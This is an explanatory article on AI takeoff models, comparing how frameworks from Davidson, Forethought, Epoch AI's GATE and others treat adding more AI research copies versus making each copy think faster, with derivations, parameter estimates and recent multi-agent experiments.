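# How AI takeoff models weigh faster-thinking researchers against more researchers

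## Why more researchers and faster researchers are different inputs

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability, though writers also use the phrase for the speed at which that happens. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would therefore set off an "intelligence explosion". Much of the recent modelling concerns a narrower case, the software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed and progress accelerates only because AI systems keep improving AI software, meaning architectures, training methods, data and the tooling around a model.

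A takeoff model is a set of equations that turns assumptions about AI research into a forecast of how fast takeoff would go. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) used an early example, the Full Takeoff Model, to estimate the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. That starting point comes before fully automated AI research. The model's inputs include the computing power needed to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms, how fast spending rises, and how quickly software and hardware research run into diminishing returns. Its outputs are software, hardware, training budgets and GDP over time.

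Davidson's best guess was that the stronger AI would need about 10,000 times as much "effective compute" as the weaker one, where effective compute means physical computing power multiplied by the quality of the software. The simulation took about 12 years to cross that gap with human investment alone, and about 5 years when AI systems took over research tasks along the way. When Davidson drew the inputs at random from ranges he found plausible, the median fell to about 3 years, with a tenth of the runs under one year and a tenth over ten. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where anyone can enter their own values and see the results.

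Other models give a condition for sustained acceleration instead of a date. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores. On their calibration, each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9%, so the feedback from better AI to more productive AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They think it is getting stronger, but stress the uncertainty in both the data and the model.

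### The standard equation

Models of this kind usually rest on some version of one equation for research progress:

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

In words, the speed of software progress depends on how much research is going on and on how good the software already is. The symbols are these:

- S is the software level, meaning how much useful AI work a fixed amount of computing power yields. If a better algorithm lets the same chips run twice as many equally able AI researchers, S has doubled.
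- dS/dt is the rate at which S rises. If S goes from 100 to 103 in a month, dS/dt is 3 per month.
- R is research effort. In the simplest case it is a headcount, say 500 researchers.
- λ is the parallelization exponent. With λ = 1, going from 500 researchers to 1,000 doubles the rate of progress. With λ = 0.5 it multiplies the rate by about 1.4.
- β is the difficulty exponent. With β = 0 a team of constant size achieves the same percentage improvement every year for ever. With β = 1 its percentage improvement halves each time S doubles.
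- a is a constant that sets the overall pace, and a modeller can choose it so that the equation reproduces today's rate of progress.

The equation comes from the economics of growth. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995) responded to earlier models that predicted what economists call a scale effect, in which an economy with more researchers should grow faster. But industrialized countries had added a great many researchers without growing correspondingly faster. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) traces this mismatch to an assumption that amounts to β = 0, under which an exponentially growing research workforce makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially.

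Jones fixed this by letting the exponent on existing knowledge fall below 1. That exponent (1−β in the notation here, φ in his) combines two opposing effects. Past discoveries make today's researchers more productive, which Jones calls standing on shoulders. But people tend to find the obvious ideas first, which leaves harder ones for later researchers, an effect known as fishing out. If the fishing-out effect is large enough, β exceeds 1 and even the absolute amount of new knowledge per researcher declines as knowledge accumulates.

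In steady growth, the equation implies that software grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. This ratio is the returns to software research, r. If r is 0.5 and research effort grows 20% a year, software improves about 10% a year. In Jones's economy, the long-run growth of research effort comes from population growth, which is set outside the equation. In a takeoff model, AI systems do the research, so better software produces more research effort from the same chips, and R rises with S. If R is proportional to S, the percentage growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λ−β). That rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, meaning r is larger than 1, and falls if λ is smaller.

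So λ matters a good deal. But Jones introduced it for human researchers, who all think at about the same speed, and their research effort can grow only by adding people. With AI researchers, research effort can also grow by making each one think faster.

### Copies, speed and waiting

Suppose a company's chips can supply 10,000 researcher-days of AI work every day. The company could run 10,000 AI researchers at human speed, 1,000 at ten times human speed, or 100 at a hundred times human speed. (On real hardware, running a model faster usually wastes some capacity.) If R counts researcher-days, all three arrangements have the same R, so the equation gives them the same rate of progress.

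Doubling the number of researchers doesn't always speed up a project as much as doubling how fast they work. If a project has ten steps, each of which needs the result of the one before and takes five working days of thought, one researcher will finish it in ten weeks. A second researcher can't start step four while step three is unfinished, and can only help with work that can be divided within a step. If two people can share one of the five days' work in each step, each step takes four and a half days and the project takes nine weeks. If the original researcher works twice as fast instead, each step takes two and a half days and the project takes five weeks, however tightly the steps depend on one another.

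Extra staff could still run a second ten-step project alongside the first, or try three approaches to step four and keep the one that works. But people working in parallel often find the same thing, and Jones expects λ to be below 1 because of this duplication. Dependence between steps is a separate reason. AI copies that share their notes perfectly might hardly ever duplicate work, but they would still have to finish step three before starting step four.

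If the project also includes a training run, the researchers must train a model on the company's chips for four weeks after step five to find out whether the idea works, and nothing else can proceed until the run finishes.

| Change | Thinking | Training run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher, human speed | 10 weeks | 4 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Twice the staff | 9 weeks | 4 weeks | 13 weeks |
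| Twice the speed | 5 weeks | 4 weeks | 9 weeks |
| A hundred times the speed | 0.1 weeks | 4 weeks | 4.1 weeks |

Neither adding researchers nor speeding them up shortens the training run. At a hundred times human speed, the thinking takes half a working day, but the whole project goes only about 3.4 times faster than at the start. A model therefore has to separate the number of parallel copies, the serial speed multiplier (how many times faster than a human each copy thinks and works), and the time that experiments take.

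The choice between more researchers and faster ones can determine whether progress accelerates. Suppose, purely for illustration, that λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6. If each doubling of the software level goes into twice as many copies, the extra research multiplies the growth rate by about 1.32 and the greater difficulty multiplies it by about 0.66. The net effect is a factor of about 0.87, so growth slows with each doubling. If the doubling goes into speed instead, and no one has to wait for experiments, the researchers do two years of work in each calendar year. The extra research then multiplies the growth rate by 2, for a net factor of about 1.32, and growth accelerates. Training runs and other delays lower that factor.

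How far down depends on whether researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking more. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. An ordinary elasticity, such as λ, is instead the percentage change in output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Brown and white eggs have a very high elasticity of substitution because a baker can use either, while eggs and ovens have a low one because extra eggs do little to make up for a shortage of ovens. When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the scarcer input limits output no matter how much there is of the other.

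The most important pair of inputs to AI research is research labour and experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish experiment compute from the inference compute that runs the AI researchers and from the compute that trains the final model. A company with a fixed stock of chips could double its number of AI researchers by giving more chips to inference, but this could leave fewer chips for testing their ideas.

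Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats these limits as the two main obstacles to an explosion on fixed hardware: the chips can only run so many experiments in parallel, and training each new generation of AI could take months. It argues that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the waits could shrink as software improves. In the example, a twofold gain in training efficiency would cut the four-week run to two weeks if the researchers kept their runs the same size. If they used the gain to train a larger model, as AI companies often have, the run would still take four weeks.

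### An earlier version of the question

The distinction between speed and numbers predates all of the AI models above. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) has separate sections on "returns on speed" and "returns on population". Yudkowsky described time, as an economic resource, as the ability of events to happen one after another, and suggested calling it "serial causal depth". For example, people had to discover electricity before they could invent the transistor. He also noted that Intel could have afforded to double its research staff, but had not done so in an attempt to get new generations of chips twice as fast. He took this as a sign that Intel expected its best future discoveries to depend on ones it had yet to make.

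He also saw that faster thinkers could end up waiting for equipment. Doubling the thinking speed of every astronomer, he wrote, would "just make them twice as frustrated about telescope time". Mathematics is at the other extreme, because it consists almost entirely of thinking. For the fields in between, he proposed a rough test based on whether laboratories close at night. A laboratory that closes so that its staff can sleep must be shorter of thought than of equipment, whereas nobody would leave a particle accelerator idle. Most laboratories do close, so he concluded that most research is not limited by its instruments. AI research seems more limited by equipment on this test, because training runs continue overnight and researchers compete for chips. Yudkowsky's own counterpoint applies here too. Human brains have never been available at higher speeds, so there has been little reason to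 build instruments that could keep up with them.

He was blunter about adding researchers. In his view, human science "scales ludicrously poorly" with more scientists, and an extra decade helps much more than extra people. He admitted this was an impression, and he offered several explanations with quite different consequences for AI. Problems may be getting harder about as fast as fields add scientists. That would mean a large β in the notation above, and we could infer nothing about λ from it. Or discoveries may depend on one another so heavily that extra scientists have little to do, in which case λ is low and AI copies would do no better. He favoured a third explanation, that human institutions waste most of the people they add, through bureaucracy and similar problems. A single AI spread over more hardware would not necessarily have those problems. All three explanations are consistent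 with slow progress by ever more scientists, so we cannot determine λ for AI researchers from the historical trend alone.

Yudkowsky left the formal modelling as an open problem. The table lists the models introduced so far, starting with the one the equation comes from.

| Author | Date | What the model simulates |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | 1995 | Long-run economic growth when researchers produce ideas and the research workforce grows with population |
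| Davidson | 2023 | Software, hardware, training budgets and GDP as AI automates a rising share of cognitive tasks |
| Forethought | 2025 | Software progress on a fixed stock of chips once AI does all AI research |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2026 | The feedback loops between AI capability and AI research, and the conditions under which progress keeps accelerating |

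## Where the exponent on parallel labour goes in the equation

The effect of an exponent of 0.7 depends on which quantity it applies to. Jones's equation applies the exponent, λ, to the number of researchers. Takeoff modellers have since applied it to total research input, dollars of research spending, labour and computing power combined, and the number of AI copies alone. Models with the same λ can therefore give different forecasts, and λ values that look far apart can be fairly close in effect.

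### One exponent for all research effort

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model has one research equation for software and another for hardware. If H is the amount of computing power that a dollar buys, and the rest of the notation is as before, they take this form:

dS/dt = aₛ · Rₛ^λ · S^(1−βₛ)

dH/dt = aₕ · Rₕ^λ · H^(1−βₕ)

The research inputs Rₛ and Rₕ grow as companies spend more and as AI systems take over research tasks. Each field has its own β, but Davidson used λ = 0.7 for both. Epoch AI coded the model, ran its simulations and wrote the interactive mathematical description that accompanies it.

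Davidson justified an exponent below 1 by pointing to duplicated work and work that is hard to divide. Neither reason is specific to 0.7, and the model represents both effects with a single exponent.

The exponent λ converts an increase in staff into an equivalent increase in speed. Suppose an AI company doubles its research staff with no loss of quality. At λ = 0.7, its research effort rises by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.6, the same as if it had kept its old staff and each of them worked 1.6 times as fast. Four times the staff would be equivalent to a speed-up of about 2.6, and ten times the staff to a speed-up of about 5.

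A modeller can then put the 1.6 into a larger equation as the growth in labour, next to a term for computing power. The 1.6 already reflects the exponent, so raising the combined total to the power 0.7 again would shrink the 1.6 to 1.4 and apply the same penalty twice.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also apply λ to total research effort, but they model technology in the whole economy. Their equation is the standard one with the general level of technology in place of S, and it has no term for computing power. They take λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4 from estimates by Bloom and colleagues for 1930 to 2015. At that λ, a hundred times as much research effort gives roughly a thirtyfold speed-up.

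Bloom and colleagues' figures also show why we can't carry λ from one model to another without its β. With λ = 1, they estimated β at 3.1. When they lowered λ to 3/4, β fell to 2.4, because the penalty on parallel work explained part of the decline in what each researcher produced. The ratio λ/β hardly moved, going from 0.32 to 0.31. The historical data constrain this ratio much more tightly than they constrain λ or β alone.

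MacAskill and Moorhouse set the growth of AI research effort separately, from trends in computing power and algorithms, and use the equation to work out how much technology that effort would produce. A ratio of 0.31 would rule out sustained acceleration if it applied to AI software with the chips held fixed, but they don't apply it that way. They calculate that to get a hundred years of technological progress in ten, research effort would first have to jump by a factor of 10^(1/λ), or 21.5, and then grow by 40% a year instead of today's 4%, reaching about 620 times today's level by the end of the decade. With λ = 1, the initial jump would be tenfold. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold each year, reaching about ten million times its starting level, and more than 300 years of progress take place in the decade.

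A constant λ is a strong assumption over that range. It implies that going from a million researchers to two million speeds up progress by the same percentage as going from ten to twenty. With λ = 3/4, and before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, ten million times the effort would make progress about 180,000 times faster. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a formula in which progress rises with the logarithm of research effort. It matches λ = 3/4 at today's level, but the percentage gain from each further doubling shrinks as researchers run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments. Under this formula, the same increase in effort makes progress only about 13 times faster. Most of the 180,000-fold speedup therefore comes from assuming that an exponent fitted to modest growth in the number of human researchers also holds for very large numbers of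 AIs.

### An exponent on dollars

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the whole economy in which investment pays for chips, hardware research and software research. Its research equations look like Davidson's, but R is annual research spending, so the model doesn't have to track human and AI labour separately. The default λ is only 0.14, so doubling the research budget raises the rate of progress by about 10%.

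That doesn't make *GATE* five times as pessimistic as Davidson about parallel work. Epoch AI gets 0.14 by multiplying two numbers. The first is 0.4, an exponent on human research labour that it bases loosely on the history of the chess program Stockfish. The second is 0.35, which converts money into labour: doubling the budget buys about 27% more research labour. The number to compare with Davidson's 0.7 is 0.4, which is still a harsher penalty but a much less dramatic one. (Anyone checking the paper will find a software default of 0.0625 in its table of parameters. It seems to have changed places with the bottom of the range, since the text and the worked calculation both use 0.14.)

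The conversion from money to labour also affects the returns to research. Epoch AI sets β at 0.32 for software by dividing the labour exponent, 0.4, by 1.25, an estimate of how many times software doubles when research labour doubles. For hardware it divides 0.4 by 5.2, a figure from Davidson's work on graphics chips, and gets about 0.077. Dividing the spending exponent, 0.14, by the same software β gives returns of about 0.44 when R counts dollars, compared with 1.25 when R counts labour.

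The difference makes sense for human researchers, since a company that doubles its budget doesn't get twice as much useful labour. It's much less clear why 0.35 should hold for AI researchers. A company that doubles its spending on computing power can run about twice as many copies of the same model, at least if it can buy the chips without driving up their price. That would move the conversion factor towards 1 and λ towards 0.4. *GATE* lets users raise λ as high as 1, or keep it low if they expect human researchers to remain the bottleneck.

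### From the exponent to a doubling time

When the chips are fixed, the first question is whether progress speeds up or slows down after AI takes over the research. Forethought's earlier paper, by Eth and Davidson, compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. The ratio of the two growth rates is r, which already includes λ because AI companies added those researchers in parallel. So we can estimate whether progress would accelerate without separating λ from β.

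Forecasting how quickly it would accelerate takes one more number. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, supplies it with a rule for how long each doubling of software takes. The rule follows from three equations, given here without the constants that only set units:

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

L = S

L is research labour, now entirely AI, and C is experiment compute. The labour exponent α is the weight on labour, so labour and compute count equally at α = 0.5. Multiplying the two terms fixes the elasticity of substitution at 1, so doubling labour always raises R by the same percentage, however scarce compute becomes. The last equation describes the feedback from better software to more AI labour.

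The derivation takes four steps:

1. Substitute the second and third equations into the first and divide by S. The growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(λα−β) · C^(λ(1−α)).
2. Hold C constant, so that only the S term changes. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα−β).
3. Turn growth rates into times. If software grows 10% faster, the next doubling takes 10% less time per unit of growth, in the sense that we divide the time by 1.1. So each doubling takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before.
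4. Define p = λα and r = λα/β. Then β = p/r, and the exponent β − λα becomes p/r − p, or p(1/r − 1).

The rule is therefore:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p measures the immediate benefit of extra copies. If a company doubled its AI researchers overnight and changed nothing else, the pace of progress would double p times. Forethought uses λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, so p = 0.3, and doubling the copies would make progress 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23 times as fast. r is the simpler equation's λ/β with α included, because research labour grows while compute stays fixed.

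If p = 0.3 and r = 2.5, which is close to Forethought's median among the cases where progress accelerates, then 1/r − 1 is −0.6 and the exponent is −0.18. Each doubling of software then takes 2^−0.18, or 88%, of the time of the one before. The pace of progress doubles after 1/0.18, or about 5.6, doublings of software (Forethought rounds this to 5), by which time software has improved about 47-fold. Progress therefore accelerates, but fairly gradually relative to the improvement in software.

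It could still be very quick in calendar time. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, and its median guess is that full automation would at first make software progress eight times faster. The first doubling would then take about 11 days. If each later doubling took 88% as long as the one before, the total would never exceed about 97 days, however many doublings there were.

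Software can't improve without limit, so Forethought adds a ceiling and lowers r by a constant amount at each doubling until r reaches zero at the ceiling. If the ceiling were 40 doublings away and r started at 2.5, r would fall to 1 after 24 doublings, and progress would slow from then on. Forethought acknowledges that r could instead fall sooner, or stay high until software is close to its limits.

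The effect of changing λ is also easy to misjudge, because it depends on whether β or r is held fixed. Forethought's median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2 and a slow acceleration in which each doubling takes 97% as long as the last. Suppose parallel work is much less useful and we cut λ to 0.3. If we leave β at 0.25, r drops to 0.6 and progress slows down, with each doubling taking 7% longer than the last. If we leave r at 1.2, β has to fall to 0.125 and progress still accelerates, but each doubling is only about 2% shorter than the last.

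Forethought takes the second approach. Its simulations draw p and r independently, on the grounds that the best evidence is about r, so a high guess for λ should come with a high guess for β. That is reasonable when the evidence comes from the ratio of software growth to researcher growth. But it means that λ affects only how sharply progress accelerates in those simulations, not whether it does. A modeller with direct evidence about β would have to let r change with λ.

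### Labour and compute together, or copies alone

Forethought's paper uses λ in two different ways. In the equations above, λ applies to R, which combines labour and compute. But when it estimates how much faster progress would become at the moment of full automation, it uses this formula for the growth rate of software:

growth rate of S = L^α · C^(1−α) · S^(−β), where L = (number of copies)^λ

The joint form applies λ to labour and compute together. The copies-only form applies λ to the number of copies before labour is combined with compute, so the penalty does not apply to compute. When compute is fixed and labour grows only through extra copies, the two forms agree exactly, because both raise the number of copies to the power λα. The doubling-time rule is the same in both forms.

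The two forms give different results when anything besides the number of copies changes. Suppose a company doubles both its copies and its experiment compute, with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6. In the joint form, R doubles and progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5. In the copies-only form, the copies contribute 2^0.3 and the compute 2^0.5, which multiply to 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The table gives the effect of each change on the pace of progress, assuming for the joint form that L counts researcher-days.

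| Change | Joint form | Copies-only form |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the copies | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Twice the experiment compute | 1.23 | 1.41 |
| Twice the copies and twice the compute | 1.52 | 1.74 |
| Same copies, each twice as fast | 1.23 | 1.41 |

The right form depends on what people mean by duplicated effort. Suppose two rival companies each test the same new training method because neither knows about the other's work. The second experiment wastes chip time as well as a researcher's time. If most duplication is of that kind, the penalty should apply to labour and compute together, as it does in the joint form. The joint form also fits if the problem is that researchers can't use the results of one experiment to design another that runs at the same time, since extra compute then has diminishing returns of its own.

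The copies-only form suits duplication that happens before anyone uses compute. For example, two researchers in one company might spend a week working out the same idea, discover the overlap and run a single experiment. Time spent on meetings and merging code is similar. Adding researchers would increase this waste, but adding compute would not. This form seems more natural for AI copies inside one company that share a record of results and one queue for experiments. The joint form seems better suited to a whole industry of competing laboratories, which is where most of the historical data come from.

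The last row of the table is a problem for the joint form in a takeoff model. One researcher who thinks twice as fast doesn't duplicate any work, but the joint form applies the same penalty as if a second researcher had been added. Forethought can avoid this because of the unit it uses. It counts software as having doubled when an improvement helps research as much as doubling the number of parallel copies would, and it converts gains in speed and capability into that unit. In the copies-only form with λ = 0.6, doubling speed is worth 1.67 doublings of copies. A modeller who made this conversion first could then use the joint form safely.

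The choice can matter even for a forecast with fixed compute, if the modeller estimates β from years when compute was growing. Suppose, for illustration, that research labour had been doubling every year, experiment compute quadrupling every year, and software doubling every three months. For software growth to stay steady, the increasing difficulty of improvements must exactly cancel the growth in inputs. In the joint form, that requires β = 0.225. In the copies-only form, compute growth contributed more to software progress, so improvements must have become harder more quickly, and β is 0.325.

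With p = 0.3 in both cases, r is 1.33 in the joint form and 0.92 in the copies-only form. The same history and the same λ therefore imply an accelerating software explosion in the joint form and a slowdown in the copies-only form. Forethought instead estimates r from the growth in the number of researchers alone, then makes several adjustments, one of which lowers r from about 4 to about 3 because experiment compute would no longer be growing. That reduction is a judgement about how much past growth in compute helped, and neither formula determines its size.

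## Estimating the exponent from evidence

Takeoff modellers have mostly put λ between 0.4 and 0.75. If a company suddenly had ten times as many equally good researchers, progress would be about 2.5 times as fast at the bottom of that range and 5.6 times as fast at the top. Most of these values are assumptions, and the few estimates that come from data measure something slightly different from the λ in takeoff models.

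### Where the usual values come from

The exponent of 3/4 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* goes back to Bloom and colleagues, who assumed it as an alternative to λ = 1 and did not estimate it. Their figures give the β that would correspond to λ = 3/4, but no particular reason to think 3/4 is right.

Davidson's 0.7 isn't much better supported, since his reasons for a penalty would fit 0.5 equally well. In a footnote to its value of 0.6, Forethought says that it knows of no good evidence about this parameter and points readers to the discussion on the website for Davidson's model. So we shouldn't treat 0.6 and 0.7 as independent estimates that happen to agree.

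Forethought allows for a lot of uncertainty by drawing p, which is λ multiplied by the weight on labour, from a range of 0.15 to 0.6 in its simulations. If labour has a weight of 0.5, λ ranges from 0.3 to 1.2. A λ above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, so the top of the range makes sense only if labour has a weight well above 0.5.

The exponent of 0.4 has at least two origins. *GATE* bases it loosely on the history of the chess program Stockfish. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has also used 0.4, which he described as around the harshest penalty he had heard of. He believed it came from studies of software engineering but didn't name them.

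Even a good study of team size in software engineering might underestimate λ, because it would typically measure how much sooner a bigger team finishes one project. An AI company can put its extra researchers on separate projects, where they don't have to wait for one another or merge their code. The penalty for adding researchers could therefore be much milder across the whole company than within a team.

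### What economists have estimated

Economists have tried to estimate the exponent from data on research in general. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) uses a meta-regression to pool estimates from many earlier studies and test which features of a study go with higher or lower estimates. The average was only about 0.2, which means that doubling the resources that go into research raises the output of new knowledge by about 15%.

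This estimate is well below the exponents on research labour in any of the takeoff models above. Forethought links to the meta-regression when it introduces the idea of diminishing returns to parallel work, but uses a value three times as high. Jones and Williams also used a value above 0.2 in a 2000 growth model.

An exponent of 0.2 may be too low for AI researchers. The underlying studies measure research resources in different ways, and Sequeira and Neves found higher estimates when the measure was labour, which is the closest match to what a takeoff model needs. The unit can matter a lot. If 0.2 were purely an exponent on spending, dividing it by *GATE*'s conversion factor of 0.35 would give an exponent of about 0.57 on labour.

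Estimates also tend to be higher when a study uses instrumental variables, a method that relies on changes in research effort that have an outside cause. This may be because research effort is hard to measure, and noise in the measurements pulls ordinary estimates towards zero.

Other findings suggest a lower exponent or make the average less reliable. Estimates are lower in samples that contain only rich countries, which seem a better match for leading AI companies. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, so the published estimates may not represent all the results economists obtained.

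| λ | Who uses or reports it | Basis | Pace with ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Alternative assumption in Bloom and colleagues | 5.6 times |
| 0.7 | Davidson | Judgement | 5.0 times |
| 0.6 | Forethought | Judgement | 4.0 times |
| 0.4 | *GATE* | Loosely, the history of Stockfish | 2.5 times |
| 0.4 | Greenblatt | Unnamed software-engineering studies | 2.5 times |
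| 0.2 | Sequeira and Neves | Average of published estimates | 1.6 times |

### Why past growth can't settle the question

Comparing the past growth of AI research teams with the growth of their output may not be enough to determine λ, because different values of λ can fit the same history, as we saw with Bloom and colleagues' figures.

Suppose a company's research staff has doubled every year, while its software has steadily doubled every eight months, which is 1.5 doublings a year. If λ = 0.75, the added staff alone would speed up software progress by 68% a year, and growing difficulty would cancel this exactly if β = 0.5. If λ = 0.3, the added staff would speed it up by only 23% a year, and β = 0.2 would be enough to cancel that. Both pairs of values fit the company's history exactly.

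| | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.3, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Past software doublings per year | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Returns to software research, r | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pace just after a tenfold jump in staff | 5.6 times | 2.0 times |
| Change in pace per software doubling, once AI copies do all the research | 19% faster | 7% faster |

(The last row leaves out any limit from experiment compute.)

We could tell the two cases apart if the number of staff changed suddenly. If the company lost half its researchers overnight, the pace of research would fall to about 59% of its old level in the first case and 81% in the second. But leading AI companies have been growing fairly steadily, and their computing power has been growing too. Takeoff models are meant to forecast AI systems taking over the research, which could increase the number of researchers very suddenly. The forecast would then depend on λ itself,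 which is hard to estimate from steady growth in the past.

Tadepalli (2026) states the problem formally in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The level of technology has no natural unit. If one economist counts an improvement as a doubling and another counts it as a quadrupling, they will get different values of β from the same history. We can observe how fast AI becomes more efficient and how fast research labour grows, and the ratio of these rates doesn't depend on the choice of unit. If we measure technology by its efficiency, the ratio gives us λ/β, but the same data don't give us λ itself.

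Tadepalli estimates only ratios. He separates efficiency, meaning how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks AI can do. In his model, a software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough, because the research tasks that AI can't do would otherwise slow down the rest.

One analysis of AI efficiency pools four estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of performance has fallen, and gets continuously compounded efficiency growth of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold. Research labour at leading AI companies has grown at 0.86 a year. Dividing efficiency growth by labour growth gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At the central value, doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is only just enough for progress to accelerate.

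The ratio is quite sensitive to the measure of efficiency. Tadepalli's preferred single estimate, based on the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, is 1.17 a year. Used alone, it would put the returns at about 1.36. The other estimates he lists include 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. So even the ratio, which is easier to estimate than λ, could be above or below 1.

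His central estimate for capability is higher, at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Both ratios exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in that result. λ isn't among the six inputs he varies, because it drops out when research labour and technology have both grown at constant rates. The model also leaves out the limits that compute for experiments could impose.

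### Experiments with growing teams of agents

A more direct approach is to give AI agents a research problem and measure how much sooner a larger group solves it. If eight agents solve it in a quarter of the time one agent needs, then 8^λ = 4 and λ is about 0.67 for that problem.

Most of the recent experiments instead give each group a fixed amount of time and compare the final scores. We can't easily convert those scores into λ, because going from 80 points to 90 might take more work than going from 40 to 80. But the experiments do provide some evidence about where extra agents stop helping.

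*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment. Up to 100 agents had 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, including mathematical proofs, cybersecurity and programs for graphics chips. When the agents worked independently and only the best result counted, the first 20 agents achieved 60–94% of the gain from about 100.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is roughly

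μ + σ · √(2 ln N)

for large N. Going from one agent to ten adds about 1.5σ to the expected best score, going from ten to a hundred adds about another 1.0σ, and going from a hundred to a thousand adds only about 0.7σ. An equation with a constant λ would instead multiply the pace of progress by the same factor each time. The two formulas measure different things, but the model gives some support to the idea that λ should shrink as the number of copies becomes very large.

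Wang and colleagues also tested teams whose members shared notes on a forum. Small teams generally did better as they grew, but on all four tasks that were tested with very large teams, a team of 100 agents scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 by 8–30% on those four tasks. Across all 12 tasks, the ten teams scored 27% higher on average than 100 independent agents. On a task that involved formalizing a mathematical theorem, the best of the ten teams scored 54.8 out of 100, while the best of the 100 independent agents scored 19.0.

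The way a company organizes its agents can therefore change the apparent penalty on parallel work, or even turn the gain from extra agents into a loss. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) similarly reports that agents with shared experience and specialized roles wrote graphics-chip programs that took 1.9–27.5% less time to run than those from agents working independently.

One result from Wang and colleagues goes against the usual argument that speed is more useful than numbers. On a machine-learning task, doubling an agent's working time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents that worked for 6 hours and shared notes gained 5.4 points. An agent that thought twice as fast for 6 hours would do about as much thinking as the 12-hour agent, so it probably wouldn't have gained much either. Current agents seem to get stuck, and the standard equation has no term for that.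 Better agents might not get stuck, and this was one task with a fairly small model.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) makes a smaller comparison of one agent with four agents working in parallel. The extra agents helped on three of four tasks, and raised the average best score by 21% on a programming-contest problem. They didn't help on the fourth task, improving the training of a small language model, which is the closest of the four to real AI research. Progress still levelled off when the agents could communicate. Communicating teams finished 13% ahead of non-communicating agents on one task and slightly behind them on another.

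The nearest thing to a published exponent for AI teams comes from Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a language model to work as a small organization, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. Lines of code grew in proportion to N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists. The exponent was 0.66 when many different strategies could work and 0.31 when the task had a single answer or a fixed specification. The lower exponent makes sense because a team reproducing an existing software library needs to write only a limited amount of code.

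The 0.41 estimate does not confirm the 0.4 above, because lines of code are a poor measure of research progress and eight specialists are very few compared with the numbers in a takeoff model. Zarov and colleagues also point out that N excludes the chief executive, so a team whose output was exactly proportional to its full size would appear to have an exponent of about 0.73 rather than 1. If the chief executive wrote as much code as a specialist, correcting for this would raise 0.41 to about 0.56, and 0.66 to about 0.9. The chief executive probably writes less, so the correction should likely be smaller.

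Zarov and colleagues also found that the agents' coordination time rose from 12% of working time with one specialist to 30% with eight. This penalty isn't severe by itself, since going from two agents to nine would still multiply the time left for other work by about 3.6, instead of 4.5, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.85. Most of the penalty in the code figures must come from something else, such as duplicated work, waiting, or a task with no room for more code.

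Their comparison of running times fits the definition of λ more closely. When organizations and a single agent generated the same total amount of text, they reached about the same average score, but the organizations took roughly a third of the time. If nine agents had been busy throughout, that would imply an exponent of 0.5. But the running times were calculated rather than measured, and the organizations didn't help on the coding benchmarks, which matter most for software research.

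*AutoScientists* (2026) reports that experiments finished 2.18 times as fast with four graphics chips as with one. That speedup corresponds to an exponent of 0.56 for experiment compute. It isn't an estimate of λ, because the number of agents stayed the same.

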